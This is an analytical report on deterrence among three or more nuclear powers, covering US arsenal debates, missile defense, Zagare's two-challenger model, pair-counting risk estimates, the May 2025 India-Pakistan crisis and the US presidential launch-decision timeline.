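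He adds that American allies might lose faith in a protector facing two large enemies, and either give in to pressure or build their own nuclear weapons. Russia would also have to be able to devastate two much more populous countries. By his reasoning, that requires a larger force than either of theirs, and those countries would be unlikely to agree to it.

The gunfighter comparison depends on how much a state would lose by waiting. Its fear of waiting is reasonable if a rival's first strike would destroy three-quarters of its warheads, but if most would survive, striking first gains little and still brings retaliation. Krepinevich calls his calculation "merely illustrative". His case is strongest for land-based missiles that carry many warheads each, which both Russia and China have been building.

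### The case for a larger American force

In 2024 the United States revised its nuclear planning guidance to require the ability to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously. *To Deter and Assure*, a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the American arsenal was not designed for that task. The arsenal consists of 400 land-based missiles, 14 submarines with 240 missiles, and 65 bombers. The replacements on order are 400 land-based missiles, 12 submarines, and 100 bombers.

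The guidance also requires the United States to threaten what its adversaries value most, including their nuclear forces as far as practicable. China has recently built more than 300 silos. Assigning two to four warheads to each silo would take at least 600 to 1,200 warheads, on top of those already assigned to Russia.

In 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission on strategic posture found that the planned US force was essential "although not sufficient", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. Reif (2026) reports in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* that the commission wanted the government to prepare to load reserve warheads, develop more options for limited nuclear use, and plan for a larger force in the longer term. Greg Weaver also concludes, in a paper for the Atlantic Council, that the United States may need more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed.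 Some analysts have called for as many as 3,500.

Some also argue that the United States needs new regional nuclear weapons. They fear that an enemy losing a conventional war could use one or two nuclear weapons and expect Washington to have no proportionate reply. Russia has far more regional weapons than the United States, and China has missiles that can reach the American base on Guam. The United States retired its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile in 2010 and now has no nuclear weapons dedicated to the Pacific. Reif, a former Pentagon official, doubts that more American regional weapons would change Russian behavior much, because Russia seems to rely on its own to make up for weaker conventional forces. He sees a better case for them in the Pacific, where they would add an option the United States lacks today, though China's reasons for wanting low-yield weapons remain unclear.

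For at least the next decade, the United States would have to rely mostly on stored warheads to enlarge its long-range nuclear force. Acton estimates that it could deploy roughly 1,000 more warheads if it also converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes back to nuclear use. New missiles and submarines beyond those already planned would come much later, and the existing program is late and over budget. The cost estimate for the new land-based missile has risen 81 percent.

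### The case that the present force is enough

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than its competitors combined to deter them. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) took up his statement in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* and argued for changing the weapons' targets. The University of Maryland's summary of the essay, *America Doesn't Need More Missiles*, describes a shift from targeting military and nuclear sites to targeting economic, industrial and other societal infrastructure, which would require far fewer missiles.

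Acton's later proposal is narrower. He would target conventional forces and the industry that supports them, and would not deliberately target populations, leaders, command systems or nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press would reserve counterforce for small arsenals such as North Korea's and for responses to limited attacks. They would threaten Russian or Chinese cities only to deter a massive attack on American or allied cities.

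Under all these proposals, D does not depend on the size of the rivals' arsenals. Russia has the same cities and factories whether it owns 1,000 warheads or 5,000, so a build-up affects the American requirement only by lowering s or p. If the United States instead targets the weapons themselves, every new Russian or Chinese launcher raises D directly.

Suppose each of three states wants r warheads for every warhead in its two rivals' combined forces. Adding the three demands, as in the parity proof, shows that all three can be satisfied only if r is one half or less. Against silos with one warhead each, r is at least two, so the race has no stopping point. Against missiles with ten warheads each, r could be as low as 0.2, so all three states could threaten both rivals' missiles at once. But a first strike also gives the greatest advantage in that case, because two warheads can destroy ten.

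Analysts disagree about whether the United States should pursue counterforce, the ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons. Supporters want it for damage limitation, which means reducing the number of enemy warheads that land on American soil. They also hope it makes American promises to allies more believable. Acton replies that mobile missiles can hide under bridges and in tunnels, that missiles in silos can be launched before the attacking warheads arrive, and that Russia and China can always build more. A study group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that supports counterforce conceded that such strikes would probably not spare the United States destruction that its leaders would consider unacceptable, but argued that saving some lives still matters. Acton answers that the policy puts more lives at risk because it makes nuclear war more likely.

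The Livermore concession comes from supporters, so it considerably weakens the case for adding a warhead whenever China adds a silo. It has little effect on the argument about regional weapons, which concerns small nuclear attacks.

Threatening a rival's society also has problems. American policy has ruled out deliberately targeting civilians since 2013. Lieber and Press call the distinction between targeting civilians and targeting military sites a "costly fiction", since many military targets are in cities and a large attack would kill millions either way. Threatening two rivals could also take slightly more warheads than the roughly 1,770 the United States deploys. Lieber and Press suggest that a force of 1,000 might guarantee 100 survivors for use against one rival's cities. At that rate, keeping 100 for each of two rivals would take 2,000. A much larger share of the warheads on submarines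 at sea should survive, but Lieber and Press warn against relying on submarines alone, because better sensors may one day expose them.

Reif takes a middle position. A review under President Obama found that the United States could meet its main targeting goals with about a third fewer deployed warheads than New START allowed. That leaves around 500 to counter China's growth. If China stops near 1,000 warheads, he thinks the case for holding US numbers steady is stronger. If it goes to 1,500 or beyond, the United States may need more. The Pentagon's latest report kept its forecast for 2030 but found that Chinese production had slowed in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

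Reif thinks much depends on whether the United States must be able to limit damage from both rivals at once, or could limit damage from one while threatening the other with punishment. Acton defends the present force without relying on either option, but most people who call for a larger force assume that the United States must limit damage from both at once.

### Missile defense

Missile defenses lower p, the share of surviving warheads that arrive, and they lower it most for a force that an attack has already reduced. Suppose A can intercept 50 incoming warheads. If B fires all 500 of its warheads before being hit, 350 arrive instead of 400. If B fires only the 125 that survive a first strike, 50 arrive instead of 100. To land 100 again, B must start with 750 warheads instead of 500. B therefore needs five extra warheads to offset each interception, or two and a half if half of its force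 is at sea.

Russia and China have this combination in mind when they object to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a system to stop any aerial attack on the United States. Acton reports that both fear American forces could destroy most of their missiles on the ground and the defenses could intercept the rest. The Kremlin has already threatened to enlarge its arsenal in response. A defense built by the United States can lead both rivals to add weapons. If each adds 250 warheads, as in the example, an American planner who must cover enemy weapons has up to 500 more to cover.

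Whether the system works as advertised may not matter much at first. Missiles take years to build, so Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the defense the United States might have in 15 years.

Acton thinks Washington would almost certainly refuse limits on missile defense, and that even strict limits might not persuade China to accept limits on its missiles. Reif is more hopeful, and suggests using the defenses as leverage to win concessions from Russia and China. China has made no offer comparable to Russia's, which has said it will discuss its regional weapons and its newer long-range systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile, only if the talks also cover American missile defenses and advanced conventional weapons.

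### The chain from the United States to Pakistan

A step that the United States takes with Russia or North Korea in mind can lead India and Pakistan to build more warheads, even if no government wants a race with the country at the far end of the chain. Suppose American defenses lower the share of China's surviving warheads that would reach their targets, and China adds warheads to restore its deterrent. India's planners then see a larger Chinese force that could destroy more of their own weapons. If the share of India's warheads expected to survive an attack fell from 0.25 to 0.2, a force of 500 would have to grow to 625 to keep 125 survivors. India's actual arsenal is smaller, but the required increase is 25 percent at any size. Pakistan cannot assume that the extra Indian warheads are meant only for China, so it has a reason to build as well.

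The evidence for this chain is stronger for China's response to the United States than for Pakistan's response to India. Reif reads China's build-up as an effort to make its forces more survivable and counter American advantages. India's longer-range missiles are consistent with a response to China. Krepinevich predicted in 2022 that China's growth might lead India to expand its arsenal significantly and Pakistan to follow. So far India's arsenal has grown modestly, and Pakistan's stockpile has not yet followed.

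The chain also makes a separate agreement between India and Pakistan hard to reach. A limit low enough to reassure Pakistan could leave India with too few weapons to deter China, and China refuses to negotiate limits on its own arsenal. India was not at the Shenzhen summit, so the dialogue promised there excludes the next state in the chain.

Krepinevich suggests that it could be safer for the three largest nuclear powers to keep something like 6,000 deployed weapons each, a level too high for others to reach, because low limits might tempt India or Pakistan to catch up. China would need almost ten times its present stockpile to reach that level. The idea also assumes that smaller states build weapons for status. If India builds them to survive a Chinese attack, a Chinese force of that size would push it to build more.

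### How Moscow and Beijing see the triangle

American writers on the two-peer problem usually compare the United States with Russia and China combined. On SIPRI's figures, Russia and China together have 5,020 warheads in their military stockpiles, and the United States has 3,700. Russia counts French and British weapons together with American ones, which gives a Western total of 4,215 against Russia's 4,400. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China while Russia insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France, the same parity problem would arise among five arsenals.

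Russia still offers to observe New START's limits if the United States does, and Lewis thinks Washington's failure to give a formal answer offended the Russians more than a refusal would have.

Chinese leaders speak more readily about relations among the great powers than about numbers of nuclear weapons. At Shenzhen, Xi called for mutual respect, regular high-level contact and notice before major sensitive actions, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. None of this requires China to reveal how many weapons it wants. Reif argues that knowing where China's build-up will end would be valuable even without a treaty, because American planners could stop preparing for the worst.

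American analysts disagree about how much to infer from the Chinese concept of *weishe*, which is usually translated as deterrence but covers forcing an opponent to act as well as stopping it from acting. The American Enterprise Institute study treats the concept as a sign that Beijing wants its arsenal for coercion, though it notes that China's growing pressure on its neighbors may only coincide with the build-up. A force built to survive an American attack would look much like one built for coercion to an outside observer.

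Russia and China are also less hostile to each other than either is to the United States. Russia helps China with early-warning technology and supplies fuel for reactors that American officials believe will support China's weapons program. American planners therefore fear that the two will fight a war together, or that one will attack while the other keeps American forces busy. But Lieber and Press note that pessimists in Beijing could fear a change of government in Moscow that brings Russia closer to Washington. Because weapons last for decades and alignments may change sooner, each of the three countries has some reason to prepare for facing the other two.

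## Crises that involve three or more nuclear-armed states

In a crisis, a government may have only hours to judge what its rivals will do. A third nuclear-armed state makes that judgment harder, even if it does not use force. In *Tripolar Instability*, Litwak (2023) describes relations among the United States, Russia and China as triangular because what one of them does affects the other two.

### What a third state can do

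The simplest danger is that a third state joins the conflict. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, hinted to Chinese diplomats that if China moved against India, the United States would oppose any Soviet interference. Neither India nor Pakistan had nuclear weapons at the time. China stayed out, but if it had acted, the war could have drawn in three nuclear-armed states: China, the Soviet Union and the United States.

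A third state may also take advantage of the distraction. If the United States were fighting Russia in the Baltic, for instance, China might blockade Taiwan while American ships and aircraft were committed elsewhere. Litwak points out that Ukraine and Taiwan matter far more to Russia and China than most of the places where the superpowers fought through proxies in the Cold War. Timing alone does not prove opportunism, though. China attacked India on October 20, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, but the overlap may have been a coincidence, since President Kennedy had not yet told the public about the missiles and the border dispute had been building for years.

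The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* notes that steps a state takes against one rival can alarm another. India's nuclear submarines are an example. China's build-up puts pressure on India's deterrent, according to Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* (2026), and the submarines help India keep a second-strike capability. But Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said in October 2026 that constant Indian patrols point toward "an offensive first-strike posture", as Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026) reports. Jamil was also urging other governments to restrict nuclear trade with India, so he had a reason to put the case strongly. Still, if Pakistani planners share his view, an Indian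 submarine that leaves port during a dispute with China could look to them like preparation for an attack on Pakistan.

A state may also blame the wrong country. Litwak thinks Russia or China might attack American reconnaissance and communications satellites during a crisis. If one of these satellites went silent while American and Chinese warships were facing each other near Taiwan, China would have an obvious motive, but Russia could have disabled the satellite, or a part could have failed. If China was not responsible and the United States disabled a Chinese satellite in response, Chinese leaders would see an unprovoked attack.

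Finally, a state could try to start a war between two others, which strategists call a catalytic war. For example, if A and B are in a crisis, C could secretly fire one missile at A from a submarine. A might then blame B and retaliate, and C's two rivals could destroy each other. C would be taking an enormous risk, because investigators might trace the missile's path or identify the source of the nuclear material from the debris, and A might retaliate against every country it suspected. A militant group that wants two states to fight has less to lose and doesn't need a nuclear weapon to provoke them.

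### Zagare's model of two challengers

In *Double deterrence*, written for a project supporting US Strategic Command, Zagare (2023) used game theory to examine when a second challenger matters. He thinks existing two-player theory is enough if the two challengers have unrelated disputes with the defender or act as one. His model covers a second challenger that acts only if the first upsets the status quo.

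The moves come in this order:

1. Challenger 1 makes a demand or leaves the status quo alone.
2. If Challenger 1 makes a demand, Defender complies or defies it.
3. If Defender complies, Challenger 2 may make a demand of its own, and Defender either complies again or fights Challenger 2.
4. If Defender defies the original demand, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. If it presses on, there is a conflict, and Challenger 2 joins it or stays out.

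What each player does depends on its type, meaning which outcomes it prefers.

| Player | Type | What the player would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Staunch | Fight before giving in to either challenger |
| Defender | Semi-Staunch | Fight before giving in to Challenger 1, but give in to Challenger 2 |
| Defender | Submissive | Give in to either challenger before fighting |
| Defender | Semi-Submissive | Give in to Challenger 1 before fighting, but fight Challenger 2 |
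| Challenger 1 | Determined | Press on if defied |
| Challenger 1 | Hesitant | Back down if defied |
| Challenger 1 | Cautious | Press on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join |
| Challenger 2 | Persistent and Opportunistic | Risk its own war with Defender, or join Challenger 1's |
| Challenger 2 | Restrained and Opportunistic | Join Challenger 1's war, but not risk its own |
| Challenger 2 | Restrained and Reluctant | Avoid both |

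There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of types. When all three players know each other's types, one can solve each game by working backward from the last move. An Opportunistic Challenger 2 can undermine deterrence before it acts. Suppose Defender is Submissive and Challenger 1 is Cautious. If Challenger 2 is Opportunistic, it would join a war, so Challenger 1 would press on. Defender foresees a war against both and complies, so Challenger 1 makes its demand. If Challenger 2 is Reluctant instead, Challenger 1 would have to fight alone and would back down. Defender could then safely defy the demand, so Challenger 1 never makes it.

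Zagare's results imply that the status quo survives in 26 of the 36 games. It always survives if Defender is Staunch or Semi-Staunch, or if Challenger 1 is Hesitant. Challenger 2's type makes a significant difference in only four games, in which Challenger 1 is Cautious and Defender would rather give in to it than fight. When all the players know each other's types, Defender and Challenger 1 never fight each other, because one of them foresees the war and avoids it. In the two games that end in war, Defender gives in to Challenger 1 and then fights Challenger 2.

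Real governments have to guess each other's preferences. To model this, Zagare temporarily drops Challenger 2. Defender can now be either Staunch or Submissive, and Challenger 1 either Determined or Hesitant. A player's credibility is the probability that it is the type that would carry out its threat. He finds five kinds of equilibrium in which players act rationally and update their beliefs as they watch each other move.

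| Equilibrium | When it can exist | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Certain Deterrence | Defender's credibility is high | Nobody makes a demand |
| Steadfast Deterrence | Defender's credibility is lower, and Challenger 1 expects even a Submissive Defender to resist often enough | Nobody makes a demand |
| Separating | Defender's credibility is in the middle | Only Determined challengers make demands, and only Staunch defenders resist |
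| Bluff | Both players' credibility is low | The status quo usually holds, but a Hesitant challenger sometimes tries its luck |
| Attack | Defender's credibility is low and Challenger 1's is higher | Challenger 1 always makes a demand and usually wins |

Steadfast Deterrence always exists alongside the Separating, Bluff or Attack equilibrium, so the same conditions that allow peace also allow a challenge.

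The Separating equilibrium carries a serious risk of war because neither side is clearly weak. War breaks out whenever a Determined challenger meets a Staunch defender. If the challenger is 50 percent likely to be Determined and the defender is 50 percent likely to be Staunch, the chance of war is 25 percent. In an Attack equilibrium where the challenger is 80 percent likely to be Determined but the defender is only 10 percent likely to be Staunch, the chance of war is 8 percent, because the defender usually gives in.

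Zagare then brings Challenger 2 back. He treats a Cautious Challenger 1 as having middling credibility, so Challenger 2 is most likely to matter in the Separating equilibrium. A hypothetical example shows how much Challenger 1's expectation about this third country could affect the chance of war. Suppose Challenger 1 has a 30 percent chance of being Determined, 40 percent of being Cautious and 30 percent of being Hesitant, and Defender is equally likely to be Staunch or Submissive. If Challenger 1 expects Challenger 2 to stay out, only the Determined type makes a demand, and the chance of war is 15 percent. If Challenger 1 is confident that Challenger 2 will join, the Cautious type acts like the Determined one, and the chance rises to 35 percent.

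The journal version, Zagare's *Two Against One* (2024), places the greatest danger just before or just after a rising challenger reaches parity with the defender. This is more an interpretation than a result, because the game has no measure of military strength and Zagare assumes that middling credibility goes with roughly equal power.

Zagare advises a defender to concentrate on deterring Challenger 1, because Challenger 2 then never gets a chance to act. This conclusion follows largely from the order of moves, since Challenger 2 can never go first. In the model, the challengers also cannot coordinate, and Defender's credibility stays the same throughout. In reality, a war with one rival could leave Defender with fewer weapons to use against the other. Zagare is unsure whether the conclusion would hold if even a Staunch Defender would rather give in than fight both challengers at once.

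The model covers a third state that joins a war or exploits a concession. It leaves out misread signals, mistaken blame, catalytic attacks and accidents, because its players always know who did what and war begins only when a player chooses it.

### Counting pairs

Another way to think about a world with more nuclear states is to count the pairs that could fight each other. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states make one pair, three make three, and nine make 36. If each pair has the same small chance p of nuclear war each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war among k pairs in t years is:

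1 − (1 − p)^(kt)

The table uses a yearly risk of 0.1 percent per pair, chosen only for illustration.

| Nuclear-armed states | Pairs | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 9 | 36 | 83% |

The last figure is far too high for a risk of that size because most pairs, such as Britain and France or India and Israel, have no quarrel that could lead to war. One could reasonably count seven hostile pairs today: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with China and Pakistan. If only these carry the 0.1 percent risk, the chance over 50 years falls to 30 percent. Britain, France and the United States would probably fight Russia together, so their three pairs with Russia are closer to one quarrel. Counting them as one leaves five quarrels and lowers the chance to 22 percent.

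One very hostile pair of nuclear states can add more risk than many friendly pairs. A pair with a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war would have about a 40 percent chance of one within 50 years. Any tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs. A German arsenal might add only one dangerous pair, with Russia, while an Iranian arsenal would add dangerous pairs with both Israel and the United States.

Counting pairs can also understate the danger, because it ignores how a third state can affect the other two. Nine states make 84 possible groups of three. Most of those groups are harmless too, but a war between India and Pakistan would be more dangerous if China might join it.

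### Whether nuclear weapons make leaders more careful

The pair count also assumes that the risk for each pair stays the same as more states acquire nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, disputed this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders can persuade themselves they will win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, but even an overconfident leader can see that losing a few cities in a nuclear war would outweigh almost any gain. Even a small arsenal can deter an attacker, who cannot be sure of destroying every warhead. New nuclear states would therefore have strong reasons to be careful and little need to match their rivals' numbers. Waltz preferred a slow spread to a rapid one, and in 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel's arsenal.

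Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that military organizations with their own habits and interests control nuclear weapons, not states as Waltz imagined them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz, Sagan argued that officers are more inclined than civilians to favor preventive war. Some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, before it could build a large arsenal. Armed services may also neglect to protect their nuclear forces from attack. The US Air Force kept its bombers at vulnerable bases until outside analysts, including Wohlstetter, pressed it to change. Accidents happen in complicated weapon systems, and organizations often hide them instead of learning from them. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states where civilians have little control over the military.

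Sagan and Waltz later disagreed about the Kargil War of 1999, which began after Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir about a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Sagan pointed to the Pakistani army's poor planning, while Waltz noted that the fighting stayed small. The case fits both arguments, because leaders may usually be careful while the organizations beneath them occasionally fail. Decades without a nuclear war cannot settle the question either, because Sagan was warning about failures too rare to show up in most years.

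Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, two economists, tried to put such arguments into mathematical form. Their article *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984) treats deterrence as a condition on the size of both arsenals. In a simplified version, A and B have M missiles each, and each missile fired at the other side's missiles destroys f of them on average. If one side fires everything in a first strike, the other keeps a share of 1 − f, and the earlier second-strike condition (leaving out losses on the way to the target) becomes:

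M(1 − f) ≥ D

If f is 0.5 and D is 100, each side needs at least 200 missiles. An arms race from 150 to 250 missiles each would make war less likely, and disarming back to 150 would make it more likely. This result is uncomfortable for advocates of disarmament, but it depends on both sides passing safely through the levels where neither can deter the other.

In an earlier paper, *Nuclear Proliferation and the Probability of Nuclear War* (1981), Intriligator and Brito distinguished deliberate nuclear wars from accidental ones. An additional nuclear state may make a deliberate attack less attractive, because the attacker would use up missiles and then face a third power. But it also brings more weapons and more crews who can make mistakes. Suppose the yearly risk of deliberate war is 0.3 percent with two nuclear states and 0.1 percent with three or more, and each state adds 0.05 percentage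 points of accident risk. Waltz's view would then hold for a third nuclear state but not for a ninth, because the total risk would fall from 0.4 percent with two states to 0.25 percent with three, then rise to 0.55 percent with nine.

### What the statistics show

*Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (2007), by Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley, used a database of international crises going back to the end of the First World War. It found that crises involving nuclear-armed states were more likely to end without violence, and that war became even less likely as more nuclear states were involved. This seems to support Waltz directly. But in many Cold War crises with three or more nuclear states, Britain and France were on the American side, so the results may be weak evidence of how three independent rivals would behave.

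In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states year by year from 1885 to 2000. Two nuclear-armed states were less likely to fight a major war than other pairs, but more likely to have smaller clashes. This matches what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which each side may feel safer using limited force because neither expects the other to start a nuclear war. When only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, war was more likely.

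Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined this evidence in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). By their calculation, the earlier results implied that nuclear-armed pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, but a few pairs over a few decades provide too little data to support that figure. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also found no significant difference in the likelihood of small clashes. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars.

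The studies disagree partly because there are few cases. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by political scientist Christopher Clary, lists only three episodes of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states: the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969, the Kargil War and the India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025. How a study treats one of them can change its conclusion. It is also hard to separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of rivalry, since some states acquire the weapons because they already have dangerous enemies.

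Schram also questions how much nuclear caution contributed to the Cold War peace. Both alliances spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack, so neither was counting on nuclear weapons to restrain its opponent, and their armies may account for some of the peace.

Political scientists usually reserve the word "war" for conflicts with at least 1,000 combat deaths. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died in the May 2025 crisis, so a study of wars between nuclear states using that threshold would leave it out.

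### India, Pakistan and China in May 2025

Pakistani analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) count the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan as the sixth since the two countries' nuclear tests in 1998. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on May 7, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, including two in Pakistan's Punjab heartland, and avoided military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds evidence for as many as four.

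India said that Pakistan sent waves of drones into Indian territory over the next two nights, which Pakistan's spokesmen denied at the time. India attacked Pakistani air defenses on May 8 and described the attack as a response of the same kind and intensity. To Pakistanis who believed their government, India was escalating, because there had been no drone attack to respond to. Both governments were trying to limit the fighting, but Pakistan's denial made India's restraint harder for Pakistanis to see.

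Vice President JD Vance said on May 8 that the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after American officials received alarming intelligence, he called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Clary points out that the call seems to have come before the heaviest fighting, so something else must have worried American officials. They may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or moving its nuclear forces. In some earlier crises, Pakistan appears to have changed its nuclear readiness mainly to get American attention. This reverses the idea of catalytic war, because the aim is to bring in a third state as a mediator.

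That night India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base, just over a kilometer from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. On the morning of May 10 its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but three hours later the defense minister said no meeting was scheduled. By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio was passing messages between the two governments, and their military operations chiefs agreed to a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon.

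President Trump later said that the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts concluded instead that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. Clary also found less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises. The intelligence that alarmed Washington remains secret, so American officials may have seen something the analysts could not.

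China was involved in the conflict between India and Pakistan, but the extent of its involvement is disputed. Pakistan fought with Chinese J-10 fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defenses. *China leveraged India-Pakistan conflict to test military edge* (The Star, 2025) reports that a US congressional commission concluded that Beijing used the conflict to test and advertise these weapons. A year later, Chinese state television interviewed an engineer who had given Pakistan technical support on site. Choi and Zhang report in *China confirms it helped Pakistan’s air force during war with India* that this was the first official confirmation of such help.

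Some Indian officials go much further. The head of a research group under India's Ministry of Defense said in an interview carried by The Japan Times (2025) that China had helped Pakistan reorganize its radars and adjust its satellite coverage of India before the fighting. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the army's deputy chief, said Pakistan had been getting "live inputs" from China on Indian positions. But *China helped Pakistan with ‘live inputs’ in conflict with India* (Arab News, 2025) notes that he did not explain how India knew. He was also arguing for better air defenses at the time.

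General Anil Chauhan, who led India's armed forces during the crisis and has since retired, was more cautious in August 2026. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, he said India cannot establish whether China passed real-time intelligence to Pakistan. He said Pakistan could have bought satellite images commercially, and that technicians from weapons manufacturers routinely support their customers. He also said Pakistani briefings had placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position. Chauhan spoke shortly before Xi was due to visit India, when both governments wanted better relations, so he too may have had a reason to play down China's role. Still, the carrier error is hard to reconcile with a constant supply of accurate Chinese targeting data.

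China also urged a ceasefire, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, but Clary could not tell whether Chinese diplomacy made any difference. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Role in the India-Pakistan Clash* emphasizes that China was not neutral. China helped one side's war effort without openly entering the war, a possibility that Zagare's model does not include. The crisis also fits the model poorly because India and Pakistan each saw itself as the defender.

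Indian beliefs about China could matter in the next crisis even if they are wrong. Eurasia Review's *Behind Pakistan Stands China* reports that Indian strategists now expect any clash with Pakistan to involve two fronts. If Indian commanders think Chinese satellites are guiding Pakistani missiles, they may try to jam or disable those satellites. China would then have a grievance against India, even if Pakistan had found its targets without them.

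Waltz's supporters can point out that both governments chose their targets carefully and stopped after four days. A later disclosure by Chauhan better supports Sagan. During the crisis, rumors spread that India had bombed Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear program, and the Indian air force denied it. Chauhan now says that India did not target the hills, but that a munition probably hit one of them by accident. India had sent it to circle near an air base about 10 kilometers away and look for radars, and it came down when it found none. Pakistani officers could have mistaken the impact for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Chauhan warned that such mistakes risk miscalculation.

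Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports that American and other analysts think outside powers may find the next crisis harder to contain. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes how much Trump's offer to mediate over Kashmir exasperated Indian officials, so India may be slower to accept American help next time. In August 2026, Turkey joined the defense arrangement between Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the three declared that an armed attack on one would count as an attack on all. Neither Turkey nor Saudi Arabia has nuclear weapons, but Turkey belongs to NATO, so an Indian strike on Pakistan could now put a treaty ally of the United States under pressure to respond.

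## From a sensor alert to a launch order

In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged strikes, issued denials and took calls from Washington over four days. A leader whose sensors report incoming nuclear missiles has only minutes to decide how to respond. The United States has published more than any other nuclear state about how its leader would use that time.

### Who can give the order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, says that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

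*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the rule to a policy paper that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. During the Cold War, officials defended it mainly by arguing that a president had to be able to respond quickly to a surprise Soviet attack. The rule also lets the president order a nuclear strike when nobody has attacked, and then there is no deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that in that case he would have asked why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. There is much less time for such questions if missiles seem to be on their way.

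### The American chain, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how long each step would take if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
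| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs him on the threat and his options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | He chooses an option and proves his identity |
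| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The satellites and the radars work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. Yet in Blair's timeline, officers may call the president several minutes before the radars can detect a threat. Both accounts could be right if officers pass on a suspicion first and a confirmed alert later. Knight-Boyle warns that a president might order a launch before data from the ground systems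 arrive.

The call begins as an emergency conference about the threat. It becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. His senior advisers are supposed to join, but they may not reach a telephone in time. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in some exercises and real incidents none joined in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

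A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a satchel containing a book of prepared strike options. Planners regularly update the options, and lawyers review them in advance. President Carter complained that the original war plans were too complicated to use in a hurry, and one former aide likened the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president who dislikes every option can ask for a new one. Planners could prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons for new objectives. The president can also wait for the incoming warheads to land before deciding.

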